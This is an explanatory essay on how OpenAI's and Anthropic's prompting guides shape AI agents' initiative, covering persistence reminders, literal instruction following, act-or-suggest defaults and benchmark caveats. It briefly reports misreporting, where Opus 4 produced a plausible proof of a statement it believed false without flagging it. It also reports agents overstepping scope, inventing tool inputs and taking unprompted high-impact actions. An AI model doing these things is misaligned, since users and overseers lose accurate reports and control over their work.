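# How OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompting guides set the initiative of AI agents

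## What eagerness means in an AI agent

Eagerness is how readily an AI agent acts on its own rather than waiting to be told what to do. An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompting guides for their models, which advise software developers on how to write instructions for a particular model or family of models. Since April 2025, much of this advice has dealt with initiative. Some of it encourages initiative and some restrains it, because some models do too little unless pushed and others do too much.

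### How an agent works

The vendor usually doesn't deal directly with the user, the person who gives the agent its task. The user works with a product, such as a code editor or a shopping assistant, that a company or developer called the operator has built on the model. The operator writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. The operator writes these instructions without knowing what a particular user will want, and the user usually never sees them.

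The model only produces text. To read a file, search the web or charge a credit card, it has to write a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs. Separate software, called the harness, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* includes the output of one such step. The system prompt in the example tells the model to fix an issue in an open-source project, and to solve it fully before coming back. The bug report is a single misspelt word, "Typerror". The model replies that this is too vague to start debugging, sets out a plan for finding the full error message, and ends with a tool call containing a command to list the files in the project's folder. The command has no effect until the harness runs it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the model can now carry on with other parts of a task while a tool runs, but the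 developer's application still runs the tool.

Each time the harness calls the model, the model can make another tool call, ask the user a question, or finish with a report. In a common design, the harness treats any reply without a tool call as the end of the turn, so a question stops the work just as a final report does. Given "Typerror", the model could reasonably have asked for the rest of the message, but it went looking instead. A long task can contain hundreds of these choices, and the model makes all of them unless the operator has programmed limits into the harness.

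### One word for four behaviours

The standard definition comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, where "agentic eagerness" means the model's "balance between proactivity and awaiting explicit guidance". Eagerness matters most in harnesses that leave the most decisions to the model. OpenAI describes a spectrum of harnesses, from those where the model makes nearly every decision to those where ordinary program code decides which step comes next.

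The definition works well enough as shorthand, but it combines at least four behaviours, and a model can show a lot of one and little of another.

An agent can investigate a lot or a little before it answers. OpenAI describes GPT-5 as thorough by default when it gathers context, and gives developers several ways to reduce this, including lowering its reasoning effort (an API setting for how much the model thinks) and setting a fixed limit on tool calls.

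Eagerness also includes whether an agent acts or only suggests. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current Claude models, gives the example of a user who writes "can you suggest some changes". Claude will sometimes only offer suggestions, even if the user wanted it to change the code.

Agents also differ in how often they ask the user questions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more likely than earlier models to ask when the answer could materially change the result. The company presents this as better collaboration but warns that the model may stop where the user expected it to make a sensible assumption and keep going.

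Finally, an agent can do more than it was asked to do. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tend to create extra files, add needless abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody wanted. Its heading for this problem, "Overeagerness", is easy to confuse with OpenAI's term "eagerness". Anthropic's heading refers to doing too much once work has begun, while OpenAI's term refers to an agent's readiness to go ahead without guidance.

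GPT-6 Astra shows why the distinctions are worth keeping. It can seem both low and high in eagerness, because it asks more questions than its predecessors but also tends to run broader tests than small coding tasks need. An operator who tries to reduce the questions with a general instruction to be more proactive may well get even more testing.

A single agent also needs different settings for different actions. OpenAI's example is a shopping agent, which should check with the user before paying for something even when it has fairly little doubt, but should almost never check before running a search.

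### The login test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, "can you look at why the login test fails?" The test signs in with a sample account and checks that the home page opens. Last week a colleague changed the login code to send people to a dashboard instead. The agent can read and edit files and run tests.

One agent opens the test, says the destination after login has probably changed, suggests updating the test, and offers to help further. If the user's question was a polite way of asking for a fix, this is a poor result, because the user has to send a second message to get one. A user who left the agent to work over lunch would come back to find the test still failing.

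Another agent finds the mismatch and sends people back to the home page. It also rewrites the session handling in the same file, renames two functions and adds error handling for cases that cannot occur. The test passes, but the user now has to read a few hundred changed lines to find the one that mattered, and the colleague's dashboard has disappeared.

Both agents were given the same sentence, which supports either way of starting. Read literally, it is a request for an explanation, but among colleagues it often means "please fix this". The vendors leave the choice to the operator. For operators who want more autonomy, OpenAI supplies a sample prompt for GPT-6 that treats "can you..." as an instruction to do the work. Anthropic supplies two blocks of system-prompt text, one that makes Claude implement changes by default and another that limits it to research and recommendations until the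 user explicitly requests an edit.

Neither reading supports rewriting the session handling. The agent that did so exceeded the scope of its task, whereas the agent that stopped at a suggestion failed to act, and the two failures need different remedies. An instruction to act by default would help with the agent that only made a suggestion, but it would not restrain the one that did too much and could easily make it worse.

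Asking the user a question is also reasonable here, because the test and the code disagree and perhaps nothing in the project shows which is right. If the agent runs the test, reads the login code and its recent history, and then asks whether the dashboard was deliberate, it interrupts the user only for the one thing it could not find out for itself. Asking the same question before opening a file would have been a nuisance.

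### Literal reading and the cost of an upgrade

How an agent interprets the login request depends partly on how literally the model reads instructions. A model that follows instructions literally does what the words state and guesses less about what their author probably also wanted. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more closely and literally than earlier models, which inferred intent more freely. The company says that prompts developers tuned for other models may not work right away, because GPT-4.1 infers unstated rules less strongly.

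An operator's system prompt might read, in full, "Help users with their failing tests." An older model might have interpreted "help" to include repairs and fixed a failing login test. Given the same prompt, a more literal model may explain the failure and stop. The operator had been relying on the older model's interpretation without knowing it, because the missing instruction caused no problems as long as the model filled it in correctly.

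Closer attention to instructions can also make an agent do more. Many operators wrote instructions in capital letters for models that underused their tools. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than their predecessors, so an instruction beginning "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" may now make them use the tool too often. It recommends the plainer "Use this tool when..." instead. A more literal model skips work the prompt doesn't mention, but it also follows exaggerated instructions as written.

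Defaults can also change between models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, set reasoning effort to "none" by default, whereas GPT-5 had set it to "medium". OpenAI explains that in GPT-5 this setting governs both how hard the model thinks and how willingly it calls tools. A developer who relied on the default and switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 therefore also lowered the reasoning effort. In its migration advice for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says the model can be too concise, at the expense of complete answers, and suggests that developers coming from GPT-5 stress persistence and completeness in their prompts.

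Operators can stay on an old model only for a while. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 launched on 22 May 2025 and were retired on 15 June 2026, after which every request to them returned an error. The models were in service for less than thirteen months, and operators got two months' warning, on 14 April 2026. Operators therefore have to move their prompts to new models about once a year, and each move can change what their agents do with a request like the one about the login test. An agent that misreads a request may have edited files before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's misreading usually produces only a disappointing paragraph.

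### What kind of evidence a prompting guide is

The guides exist largely to make these moves easier, but they are advice. Unlike a specification, they don't commit the vendor to behaviour that a developer could point to if the model acted differently. OpenAI describes the GPT-4.1 tips as the product of extensive internal testing, reminds developers that language models are nondeterministic (the same prompt can produce different results on different runs), and urges them to build their own evaluations. The GPT-5 guide draws on OpenAI's experience of training and applying the model, and on prompt work by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor and tested GPT-5 before release. The sample prompts for GPT-6 address behaviour that OpenAI observed in GPT-6 Astra, and the company offers them as a starting point for the rest of the family. Anthropic is the most explicit about how far its advice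 applies. It says developers should treat a technique that names a model as measured on that model, and check it again before using it on another.

Figures are rare where eagerness is concerned. The GPT-5 guide does contain a before-and-after comparison, a rise from 73.9% to 78.2% on Tau-Bench Retail, a test of customer-service agents. But OpenAI got that gain by switching to a programming interface that preserves the model's reasoning between tool calls. The guide's sample prompts for more or less eagerness come with no scores at all. In the GPT-4.1 guide, OpenAI asserts that one firm sentence is "almost always sufficient" to correct unwanted behaviour, without a count of how often it tried. (The same guide does report a benchmark gain for three short reminders to agents.)

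The guides' descriptions of default behaviour are probably more trustworthy than the fixes they recommend. A vendor has run its model on far more tasks than any outsider, and it has little to gain from saying that the model over-engineers or stops too early. But it does have a reason to overstate how well the fixes work, because a flaw seems minor if one added paragraph can fix it. Vendors sometimes report fixes that fail. Anthropic found that, at medium effort and above, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking.

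The GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 guides each cover one generation of models, while Anthropic revises a general page as models come and go, so its current wording is not what developers read when Claude 4 came out. The table therefore gives the dates when the models became available to developers, as recorded by OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than the dates of the guides. For GPT-4.1 the two dates are probably the same, since OpenAI's launch post already referred developers to a prompting guide. The table omits the newest OpenAI models, presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, because the GPT-6 guide did not cover them as of November 2026.

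| Guidance | Vendor | Release of the models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 |
| Claude 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 (Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude 4.5 to 4.8 | Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025; Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025; Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026; Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026; Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025; GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025; GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026; GPT-5.5, 24 April 2026; GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 |
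| Claude Fable 5 and later models | Anthropic | Fable 5, 9 June 2026; Sonnet 5, 30 June 2026; Opus 5, 24 July 2026; Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026; Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026; Sonnet 5.5, 28 September 2026; Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 |

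## OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide and agents that stop too soon

The first problem OpenAI addresses in its April 2025 guide to GPT-4.1 is that agents hand work back before finishing it. This is probably related to how literally the model reads instructions, though OpenAI doesn't make that connection. An agent built on an earlier model might keep working because that was the obvious thing to do, but a developer who wants GPT-4.1 to keep working has to say so in the prompt. In IT Brew's *How to instruct an OpenAI LLM* (2025), Michelle Pokrass, OpenAI's post-training lead, calls GPT-4.1 "a very literal model" and advises developers to be as specific as possible.

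Literal reading has advantages too. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, that unnecessary code edits fell from 9% with the older GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-4.1. An agent built on GPT-4.1 is therefore less likely to rewrite the session handling when a user asks about a login test.

OpenAI's test results suggest some caution about its claim that one firm sentence almost always corrects unwanted behaviour. On the hard prompts in an internal test of instruction following, GPT-4.1 scored 49.1%, compared with 29.2% for GPT-4o and 54.0% for the larger GPT-4.5. Those prompts combine a task with demands about things like format and length, which is harder than obeying one sentence about one behaviour. The claim may therefore hold for an instruction to keep going but not for one rule among many in a system prompt.

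### The three reminders

OpenAI recommends putting three kinds of reminder in every agent prompt, although it marks the one about planning as optional.

The persistence reminder tells the model that it is an agent and should "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved", ending its turn only when it is sure that the problem is solved. Stopping early does little harm in a chat, because the person reads the reply and writes again, but it halts the work of an agent, where a reply without a tool call usually ends the turn. The developer kangax describes this problem in *Fast, Cheap, or Smart*. GPT-4.1 would often explain what to do instead of doing it. kangax then came across OpenAI's guide, which advises prompting the model to act as an agent.

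An agent can also stop by accident. A model may write "I'll now run the tests" but attach no tool call, so the harness ends the turn and the tests never run. To prevent this, the long prompt OpenAI used for its benchmark runs tells the model to actually make any tool call it says it will make.

The tool-calling reminder is an instruction to check with tools when the model is unsure about a file or the structure of the code: "do NOT guess or make up an answer". Language models can write a plausible description of a file they have never opened, and a coding agent that does so may try to fix a function that doesn't exist. Because the reminder applies when the model is unsure, it helps less when the model is confidently wrong.

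The planning reminder begins "You MUST plan extensively before each function call" and asks for equally extensive reflection on the results. It also tells the model not to do the whole job as a string of tool calls with no text in between. Of the guide's reminders, this one depends most directly on the fact that GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so it doesn't write a private chain of thought before it answers. Since a language model produces each piece of text from the text that comes before it, a plan in the visible reply gives GPT-4.1 more than the last command's output to use in choosing the next command. OpenAI describes the effect as the model "thinking out loud", and notes that this kind of step-by-step prompting uses more tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

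The lack of built-in reasoning probably also helps explain the other two reminders. A reasoning model can use its private thinking to check whether the job is finished or whether it needs to look up a fact. GPT-4.1 doesn't do this thinking, so the developer has to prompt it to check. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI also included a persistence reminder in its guide to GPT-5, which does reason.

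None of the reminders specifies how far a task extends. Suppose the user asks why the login test fails, and the agent's prompt contains OpenAI's persistence reminder. Read literally, the query is resolved once the agent has explained the failure. But the reminder's second sentence refers to the problem being solved, which sounds more like a repair. This gives the agent a reason to keep working but no clear instruction about whether to edit anything, so an operator who cares about that has to specify it separately.

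The reminders may not prevent one kind of early stopping. In isolated cases, OpenAI saw GPT-4.1 resist producing very long, repetitive output, such as an analysis of hundreds of items one by one. OpenAI suggests firmly instructing the model to produce the output in full, or breaking the job into smaller parts.

### What the benchmark figures measure

The evidence for the reminders comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Each task comes from a resolved bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes all the hidden tests, some of which failed on the original code and some of which already passed.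 Experienced developers judged that only 45 of the 500 tasks would take more than an hour.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems, the best result at the time for a model without built-in reasoning. The launch announcement gives the score as 54.6%, which leaves out 23 tasks that would not run on OpenAI's systems. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 52.1%.

OpenAI credits the three reminders with a gain of "close to 20%". It also reports that prompting the model to plan explicitly raised the pass rate by 4%, and that passing tools through the API raised it by 2%. The latter means listing the tools in a dedicated field of the request instead of describing them in the prompt and writing code to extract tool calls from the model's text.

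The guide doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. In the launch announcement, OpenAI marked gains in percentage points with "abs". The table shows what GPT-4.1 would have scored before each change under either reading, assuming each change brought it to 55%.

| Change | Reported gain | Earlier score if the gain is in percentage points | Earlier score if the gain is relative |
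|---|---|---|---|
| Three reminders | close to 20% | about 35% | about 46% |
| Explicit planning | 4% | about 51% | about 53% |
| Tools passed through the API | 2% | about 53% | about 54% |

If the gain from the reminders is in percentage points, GPT-4.1 without them would have scored about the same as GPT-4o, which solved 33.2%, and the reminders would account for most of the improvement that OpenAI advertised at launch. If the gain is relative, the reminders added about nine points, which is still a lot for three short paragraphs.

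Either way, chance is unlikely to explain a gain of that size. The smaller figures are much less reliable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on all 500 tasks without changing anything between runs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be only noise. Their power analysis, as summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), found that it takes about nine runs to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one.

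OpenAI doesn't state how many runs it used for any of its figures. Bjarnason and colleagues tested open-weight models, so GPT-4.1's scores could vary less or more between runs than those models' scores did. But if OpenAI compared single runs, the 2% gain could easily be due to chance, and perhaps the 4% gain as well.

Readers also can't tell how much each reminder contributed, because OpenAI reports one figure for all three together and a separate one only for planning. Subtracting 4 from 20 would give the combined effect of persistence and tool use only if both figures came from the same setup and the effects simply added up. They may not, because a model that keeps going for longer has more steps to plan, so planning could help more alongside the persistence reminder than without it. OpenAI could have answered the question by testing each reminder alone, or by counting how often the agent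 quit early, which is the behaviour developers want to change, with and without the reminders.

OpenAI reached its highest score, 55%, partly through a prompt much longer than the three reminders. The published prompt contains an eight-step workflow, instructions to test repeatedly and a warning that the result will be judged by hidden tests. Near the top, it repeats the instruction to keep going in several different wordings. A developer who copies only the three reminders shouldn't expect the same score.

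Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. In its 2024 post, OpenAI noted that the older GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a related set of tasks, depending on the harness. Epoch AI, an AI research group, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that models' scores rose significantly in February 2026, when the group upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits.

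A more basic problem is that the benchmark is unusually favourable to persistence. Every task has a known solution and there is no user to consult, so an agent gains nothing by stopping to ask a question. The tests catch an agent that breaks existing features, but they don't penalise extra files, needless abstractions or an hour of wasted computing. For operators of a shopping assistant or a shared code base, a gain of nearly 20% could come with problems that OpenAI didn't measure.

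OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In one case, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, evidently from their training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

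These faults cast more doubt on the 55% score than on the comparisons. The bad tests and any solutions GPT-4.1 had memorised were the same with and without the reminders, so they can't easily explain the difference in scores. But the faults do make the prompt look odd, because OpenAI was ordering the model never to stop before solving the problem, and some of the benchmark's problems were close to impossible.

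### A rule with no way out

Firm instructions can also cause failures. OpenAI includes an example in a list of common failure modes, which it says are not unique to GPT-4.1. A developer writes "you must call a tool before responding to the user". If the user hasn't supplied what the tool needs, the model may invent the inputs or send empty values.

OpenAI's sample prompt for a fictional phone company, NewTelco, shows how this can happen. Under the prompt, the agent must always call a tool before answering a factual question about a customer's account. The account tool requires a phone number, but one of the sample questions, "Why was my last bill so high?", doesn't include one. Asking the customer for it would mean responding before calling a tool, so the agent can satisfy every rule as written only by making up a number.

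An empty value would probably just cause an error. An invented number is worse because it might belong to another customer, and the agent could then explain that customer's bill.

The remedy is to add a clause telling the agent to ask the user for information if it doesn't have enough to call the tool. In NewTelco's prompt, this clause comes directly under the rule it qualifies. OpenAI says only that the clause "should mitigate" the problem and gives no figures, but the clause does let the agent obey the rule without making anything up.

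The persistence reminder has the same weakness, but here the guide offers no remedy. An agent that may stop only when it is sure the problem is solved isn't allowed to stop when it can't solve the problem, such as when it lacks a password or the bug is in a service it can't reach. It can continue indefinitely or wrongly judge a poor fix to be good enough. As in the NewTelco example, an operator could let the agent stop and report when it lacks information or access. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 develops such clauses, known as escape hatches, more fully.

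### When two instructions conflict

Developers who can't get the behaviour they want should first look for conflicting, incomplete or wrong instructions in their own prompt, according to OpenAI. When two instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one closer to the end. (GPT-5 handles contradictions differently.)

This affects the reminders, because OpenAI advises developers to start agent prompts with them. If a prompt opens with the persistence reminder and says forty lines later, "Check with the user before changing any file," GPT-4.1 will probably check, but if the two were swapped, it would probably go ahead. The operator may never have noticed the conflict, since each instruction makes sense on its own and different people may have written them months apart.

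The same tendency may help explain why one corrective sentence seems to work so well. Developers often add a correction at the bottom of the prompt, where GPT-4.1 gives it the most weight. But the instruction it overrides stays in the prompt. After a year of such corrections, the agent's behaviour can depend on the order of the paragraphs, and somebody who tidies the prompt can change that behaviour by accident. It is therefore safer to delete the older instruction than to add another that overrides it.

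OpenAI also advises developers not to start with capital letters, or with the promises of tips and bribes that some used to put in prompts. GPT-4.1 may follow such emphasis too strictly, especially in prompts written for earlier models. Yet OpenAI's own planning reminder contains a capitalised "MUST", and the benchmark prompt has a whole sentence in capitals. Presumably OpenAI found the emphasis worthwhile on a benchmark that doesn't penalise excess effort. In a customer-service agent, the same capitals could make the agent treat a sensible preference as a rule and apply it where it doesn't fit.

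### What survives of the advice

By February 2026, newer models had surpassed GPT-4.1's scores, with the best reaching 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT that month. Developers can still use it, but OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 and recommends the small model GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. In November 2026, an active thread on OpenAI's developer forum asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

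OpenAI's current page for the model, *Using GPT-4.1*, keeps the old text, including the benchmark figures, and adds a short checklist for developers moving a product to GPT-4.1. The steps include checking how prompts read when taken literally, passing tools through the API, removing settings meant for reasoning models and testing the results. The checklist still includes explicit rules about persistence and tool use, but only "where needed", whereas the older text recommends them for all agent prompts. The checklist doesn't mention the planning reminder.

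The advice to add a persistence reminder "where needed" is better, although following it takes more work. The developer has to run the agent without the reminder on typical tasks and see how often it stops early.

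## Anthropic's Claude 4 guide and the request to act

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 five weeks after GPT-4.1, and its guide to them contained much the same warning as OpenAI's. Anthropic had trained the models for "more precise instruction following", and customers who liked the way earlier Claude models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for that behavior. OpenAI was concerned about agents that hand work back unfinished, while Anthropic described models that finish what the request names but leave out the additions an older model would have made.

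Anthropic revised the guide several times during 2025, and the parts that matter most for agents arrived only in the autumn.

### The dashboard example

Anthropic illustrates the point with two versions of a request. The less effective one is "Create an analytics dashboard." The more effective one adds two sentences asking for "as many relevant features and interactions as possible" and a "fully-featured implementation" that goes beyond the basics.

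The longer request names no specific features, so the model still has to guess which figures the dashboard should show and who will read it. The extra sentences only specify how much the model may add, which older Claude models apparently assumed without being told.

Asking for "as many as possible" features works well for a demonstration, but less well for someone who needs three charts by Monday, because the request has no clear limit and the user has to check every extra control. In its advice for developers moving from older models, Anthropic also suggests asking for particular features, such as animations, by name. This more exact request leaves less for the model to invent, though the user has to think harder about what they want.

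Encouragement in a user's request for a dashboard applies only to that job, but if an operator puts "go beyond the basics" in the system prompt, it applies to everything the agent is asked. That includes the question about the login test, where it gives the agent a reason to rewrite the session handling.

Opus 4 may not have needed encouragement to do more when working in existing code. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, which reports its safety tests, describes how Opus 4 tends by default to clean up code broadly when asked for only one specific change. The guide and the system card can both be right, since a model can add few features to a new dashboard and still tidy too much of an old file. But a developer who had read only the guide would have expected Opus 4 to do too little, and would have been surprised when it did more than a small edit required.

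The guide gave Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 the same advice, although Anthropic's tests suggest that Opus 4 took more initiative. Anthropic used a classifier to search 414 transcripts of automated test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 cases with Opus 4, 45 with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 36 with Sonnet 4. Many of the conversations used contrived scenarios, so the counts aren't rates for everyday use.

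### Giving the reason for a rule

Anthropic also advises developers to give reasons for their instructions. Its example of a weak instruction is "NEVER use ellipses". The stronger version adds that the response will be read aloud by a text-to-speech engine, which won't be able to pronounce ellipses.

The rule alone bans only ellipses, so a model can follow it and still produce a table, a long web address or a row of emoji, all of which are unpleasant to listen to. If the prompt also includes the reason, that a speech engine will read the output aloud, the model can infer that these are unwelcome too, even though the operator didn't think to list them. It can also infer that the rule doesn't apply when the user asks for a document to print, since no speech engine will read it.

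Anthropic trained these models to follow instructions more precisely, so they guess less about what an instruction is for and gain more when the prompt explains its purpose. Anthropic gives no measurements of this benefit and says only that Claude is "smart enough to generalize from the explanation".

The same technique also works for agents. Suppose an operator writes, "Never edit files in the build folder, because the nightly build overwrites them." The agent can infer that a fix belongs in the source files, where it will last, and may recognise another folder of generated files the operator forgot to mention.

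A reason can also lead an agent to make an exception. If the prompt tells an agent to ask before deleting data because there are no backups, an agent that finds a backup might delete the data without asking. Anthropic's improved instruction about ellipses keeps the word "never" and adds a reason. When a mistake would be serious, it's probably worth adding that the rule holds even if the reason seems not to apply.

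### When the advice about acting appeared

In August 2025, Anthropic's guide covered Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but did not address whether a request for suggestions should lead to edits. By October, Anthropic had added Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to the guide, along with a section called "Tool usage patterns". That section contrasts suggesting changes with making them, and includes the two opposing blocks of system-prompt text.

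The October text attributes the behaviour to Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic probably added this material for that model's release on 29 September. Anthropic's summary of what was new in Sonnet 4.5 also lists more precise adherence to coding specifications as an improvement over Sonnet 4. The dashboard and ellipsis examples are older and probably predate Opus 4.1, because *Claude 4 Prompt Engineering Best Practices*, an undated paraphrase of the guide that covers only Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, includes both. A developer who moved to Claude 4 that summer therefore had general advice to be explicit, but no ready-made text for choosing between an agent that acts and one that advises.

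In the October contrast, Anthropic recommends replacing "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" with "Change this function to improve its performance". The rewording replaces the verb "suggest" with "change" and narrows "improve" to performance. Anthropic's other example, "Make these edits to the authentication flow", is a plain order. Anthropic is slightly inconsistent about the problem, writing in the explanation that Claude "sometimes" stops at suggestions but in the example's label that it "will only suggest".

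Rewording helps people who know that Claude may take a polite question literally, but most users of a coding product will never read a developer guide, and the operator can't ask them all to change how they write. The two blocks therefore go in the system prompt, which the operator can change.

### The two blocks, line by line

Anthropic wraps the first block in a `default_to_action` tag and opens it by telling Claude to "implement changes rather than only suggesting them" by default. A user who writes "just explain, don't touch anything" should still get an explanation, because a clear instruction overrides the default.

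Under the second sentence, Claude should respond to an unclear request by trying to "infer the most useful likely action and proceed", using its tools to find missing details instead of guessing them. Claude may therefore guess what the user wants, but it should check what the code contains. This division is sensible, but tools can't always supply the missing detail, such as whether the colleague in the login example meant to change the destination.

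Under the third sentence, Claude has to infer whether the user intends a particular tool call, such as reading or editing a file, and act accordingly. This restores some of the discretion that the first sentence removed, since Claude may conclude that the user wanted no edit. The third sentence also applies the same test to reading and editing files, though a mistaken read does almost no harm.

Under the opposite block, `do_not_act_before_instructions`, Claude must not start implementing or change files without a clear instruction. When the user's intent is ambiguous, it should provide information, do research and make recommendations, so it can still do a lot of work, including reading the whole project. It may make edits, modifications or implementations only when the user "explicitly requests them", even if it seems obvious that the user wants a fix and forgot to ask.

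The word "action" is a little vague here. Research also requires tool calls, so Anthropic evidently means actions that change something. Running a test suite could count as research or action, because some tests write to a database.

For a clear order such as "Change this function", the two blocks should produce the same edit. For a request like the one about the login test, an agent with `default_to_action` will probably change either the test or the login code, guessing which to change. With the other block, it will explain the mismatch and recommend a fix. Neither block mentions asking the user a question. Anthropic gives no figures for how often either block changes what Claude does. Both are still in Anthropic's guide a year later, with only typos corrected.

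### Controls the guide lacked

OpenAI's April guide to GPT-4.1 and August guide to GPT-5 offered several controls that the 2025 versions of Anthropic's guide did not. The table lists the main ones.

| Control | OpenAI's guides | Claude 4 guide, August 2025 | Claude 4 guide, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep working until the task is done | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | No | For very long tasks |
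| Instruction to check files instead of guessing | GPT-4.1 | No | Yes |
| Instruction to reflect on tool results | GPT-4.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Setting for reasoning effort | GPT-5 | No | No |
| Fixed limit on tool calls | GPT-5 | No | No |
| Test for when to stop searching | GPT-5 | No | No |
| Different caution for different tools | GPT-5 | No | No |

Anthropic's persistence instruction in October addressed a narrower problem than OpenAI's. Anthropic had seen Claude wrap up its work as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Some harnesses shorten or save the earlier text so that the model can continue. For those harnesses, Anthropic suggested telling Claude never to "artificially stop any task early", however little room remains. Like the persistence reminder for GPT-4.1, this prompt has no exception for an agent that can't finish.

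However, both versions also include a sample prompt meant to stop Claude from writing code that merely passes the tests. The prompt asks Claude to tell the user if a task is infeasible or if any of the tests are wrong, which may apply to the login test.

The Anthropic system card shows what can happen without that permission. During training, Anthropic accidentally gave Opus 4 a false mathematical statement to prove. The model concluded in its private reasoning that the statement was false, but then wrote a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the problem.

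### Tool-call ranges in Claude's own products

The guide contained no numerical budgets, but Anthropic used them in its own chat product. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), went through the system prompt for Claude's web and mobile apps a few days after the launch. Anthropic publishes most of that prompt, but the instructions for tools came from a leaked copy. Developers who built on Claude 4 through the API got none of these instructions.

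Willison counted 6,471 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of instructions for the search tool alone. A question that Claude classes as research gets between 2 and 20 tool calls, depending on its difficulty:

- 2 to 4 for a simple comparison
- 5 to 9 for an analysis of several sources
- 10 or more for a report or a detailed strategy.

Complex questions containing terms such as "deep dive" or "comprehensive" require at least five calls, and those that need both the web and a company's internal tools require at least three.

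Several of these numbers are minimums, which suggests that Anthropic worried more about thin research than about waste. Willison proposes reading any system prompt as a list of things the model did before someone told it not to. On that reading, earlier versions of Claude probably gave up on hard questions after too few searches. Yet under the same prompt, Claude should answer directly and offer to search when it is unclear whether a question needs a search. This is closer to `do_not_act_before_instructions` than to `default_to_action`, even though searching can do very little harm.

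The ranges don't transfer well, even between Anthropic's own products. Anthropic explains that in its separate Research feature, a lead agent hands parts of a question to other agents that work in parallel. According to ZenML, a company that makes software for machine-learning teams, the prompts for that feature allot 3 to 10 calls to simple fact-finding. A direct comparison gets two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each, or 20 to 60 calls in total, while the chat prompt allots 2 to 4 to a simple comparison. Other operators would have to find their own numbers by testing.

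Developers could also cap searches outside the prompt. In its 2025 documentation for the web search tool, Anthropic describes a `max_uses` setting, which limits the number of searches in one request and returns an error if Claude attempts more. Searches cost $10 per thousand, so an answer that took 20 searches cost 20 cents before any charge for text. Unlike a limit written in the prompt, `max_uses` works even if Claude doesn't follow instructions, but it applies only to web searches.

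### What a two-way default leaves out

The two blocks depend on how clearly the user has asked for something, which is a poor guide to how risky the action is. Suppose an agent can edit files and manage branches, the parallel copies of a project where developers keep unfinished work. A user writes, "can you do something about the old branches?" With `default_to_action`, the most useful likely action is to delete them, and somebody may lose a week's work. The cautious block prevents that, but it also makes the agent wait for permission to correct a spelling mistake. And it gives no protection against an explicit request to "delete the old branches" from a user who may not know what is in them.

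In its GPT-5 guide that August, OpenAI had already applied the idea behind its shopping-agent example to coding. It said that an agent should check with the user at a much lower level of doubt before deleting a file than before searching the code.

Anthropic also sorted actions by risk in Claude Code, its own coding agent, at about the time it gave other developers two prompt blocks that make no such distinction. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the agent's instructions before and after the September release of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had softened many of them, so that a command to answer in fewer than four lines became a remark that concise answers are generally that short. But it had tightened the rules for git, the program that manages versions of the code. The new prompt forbids destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them, and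 forbids overwriting the shared history of the main branch.

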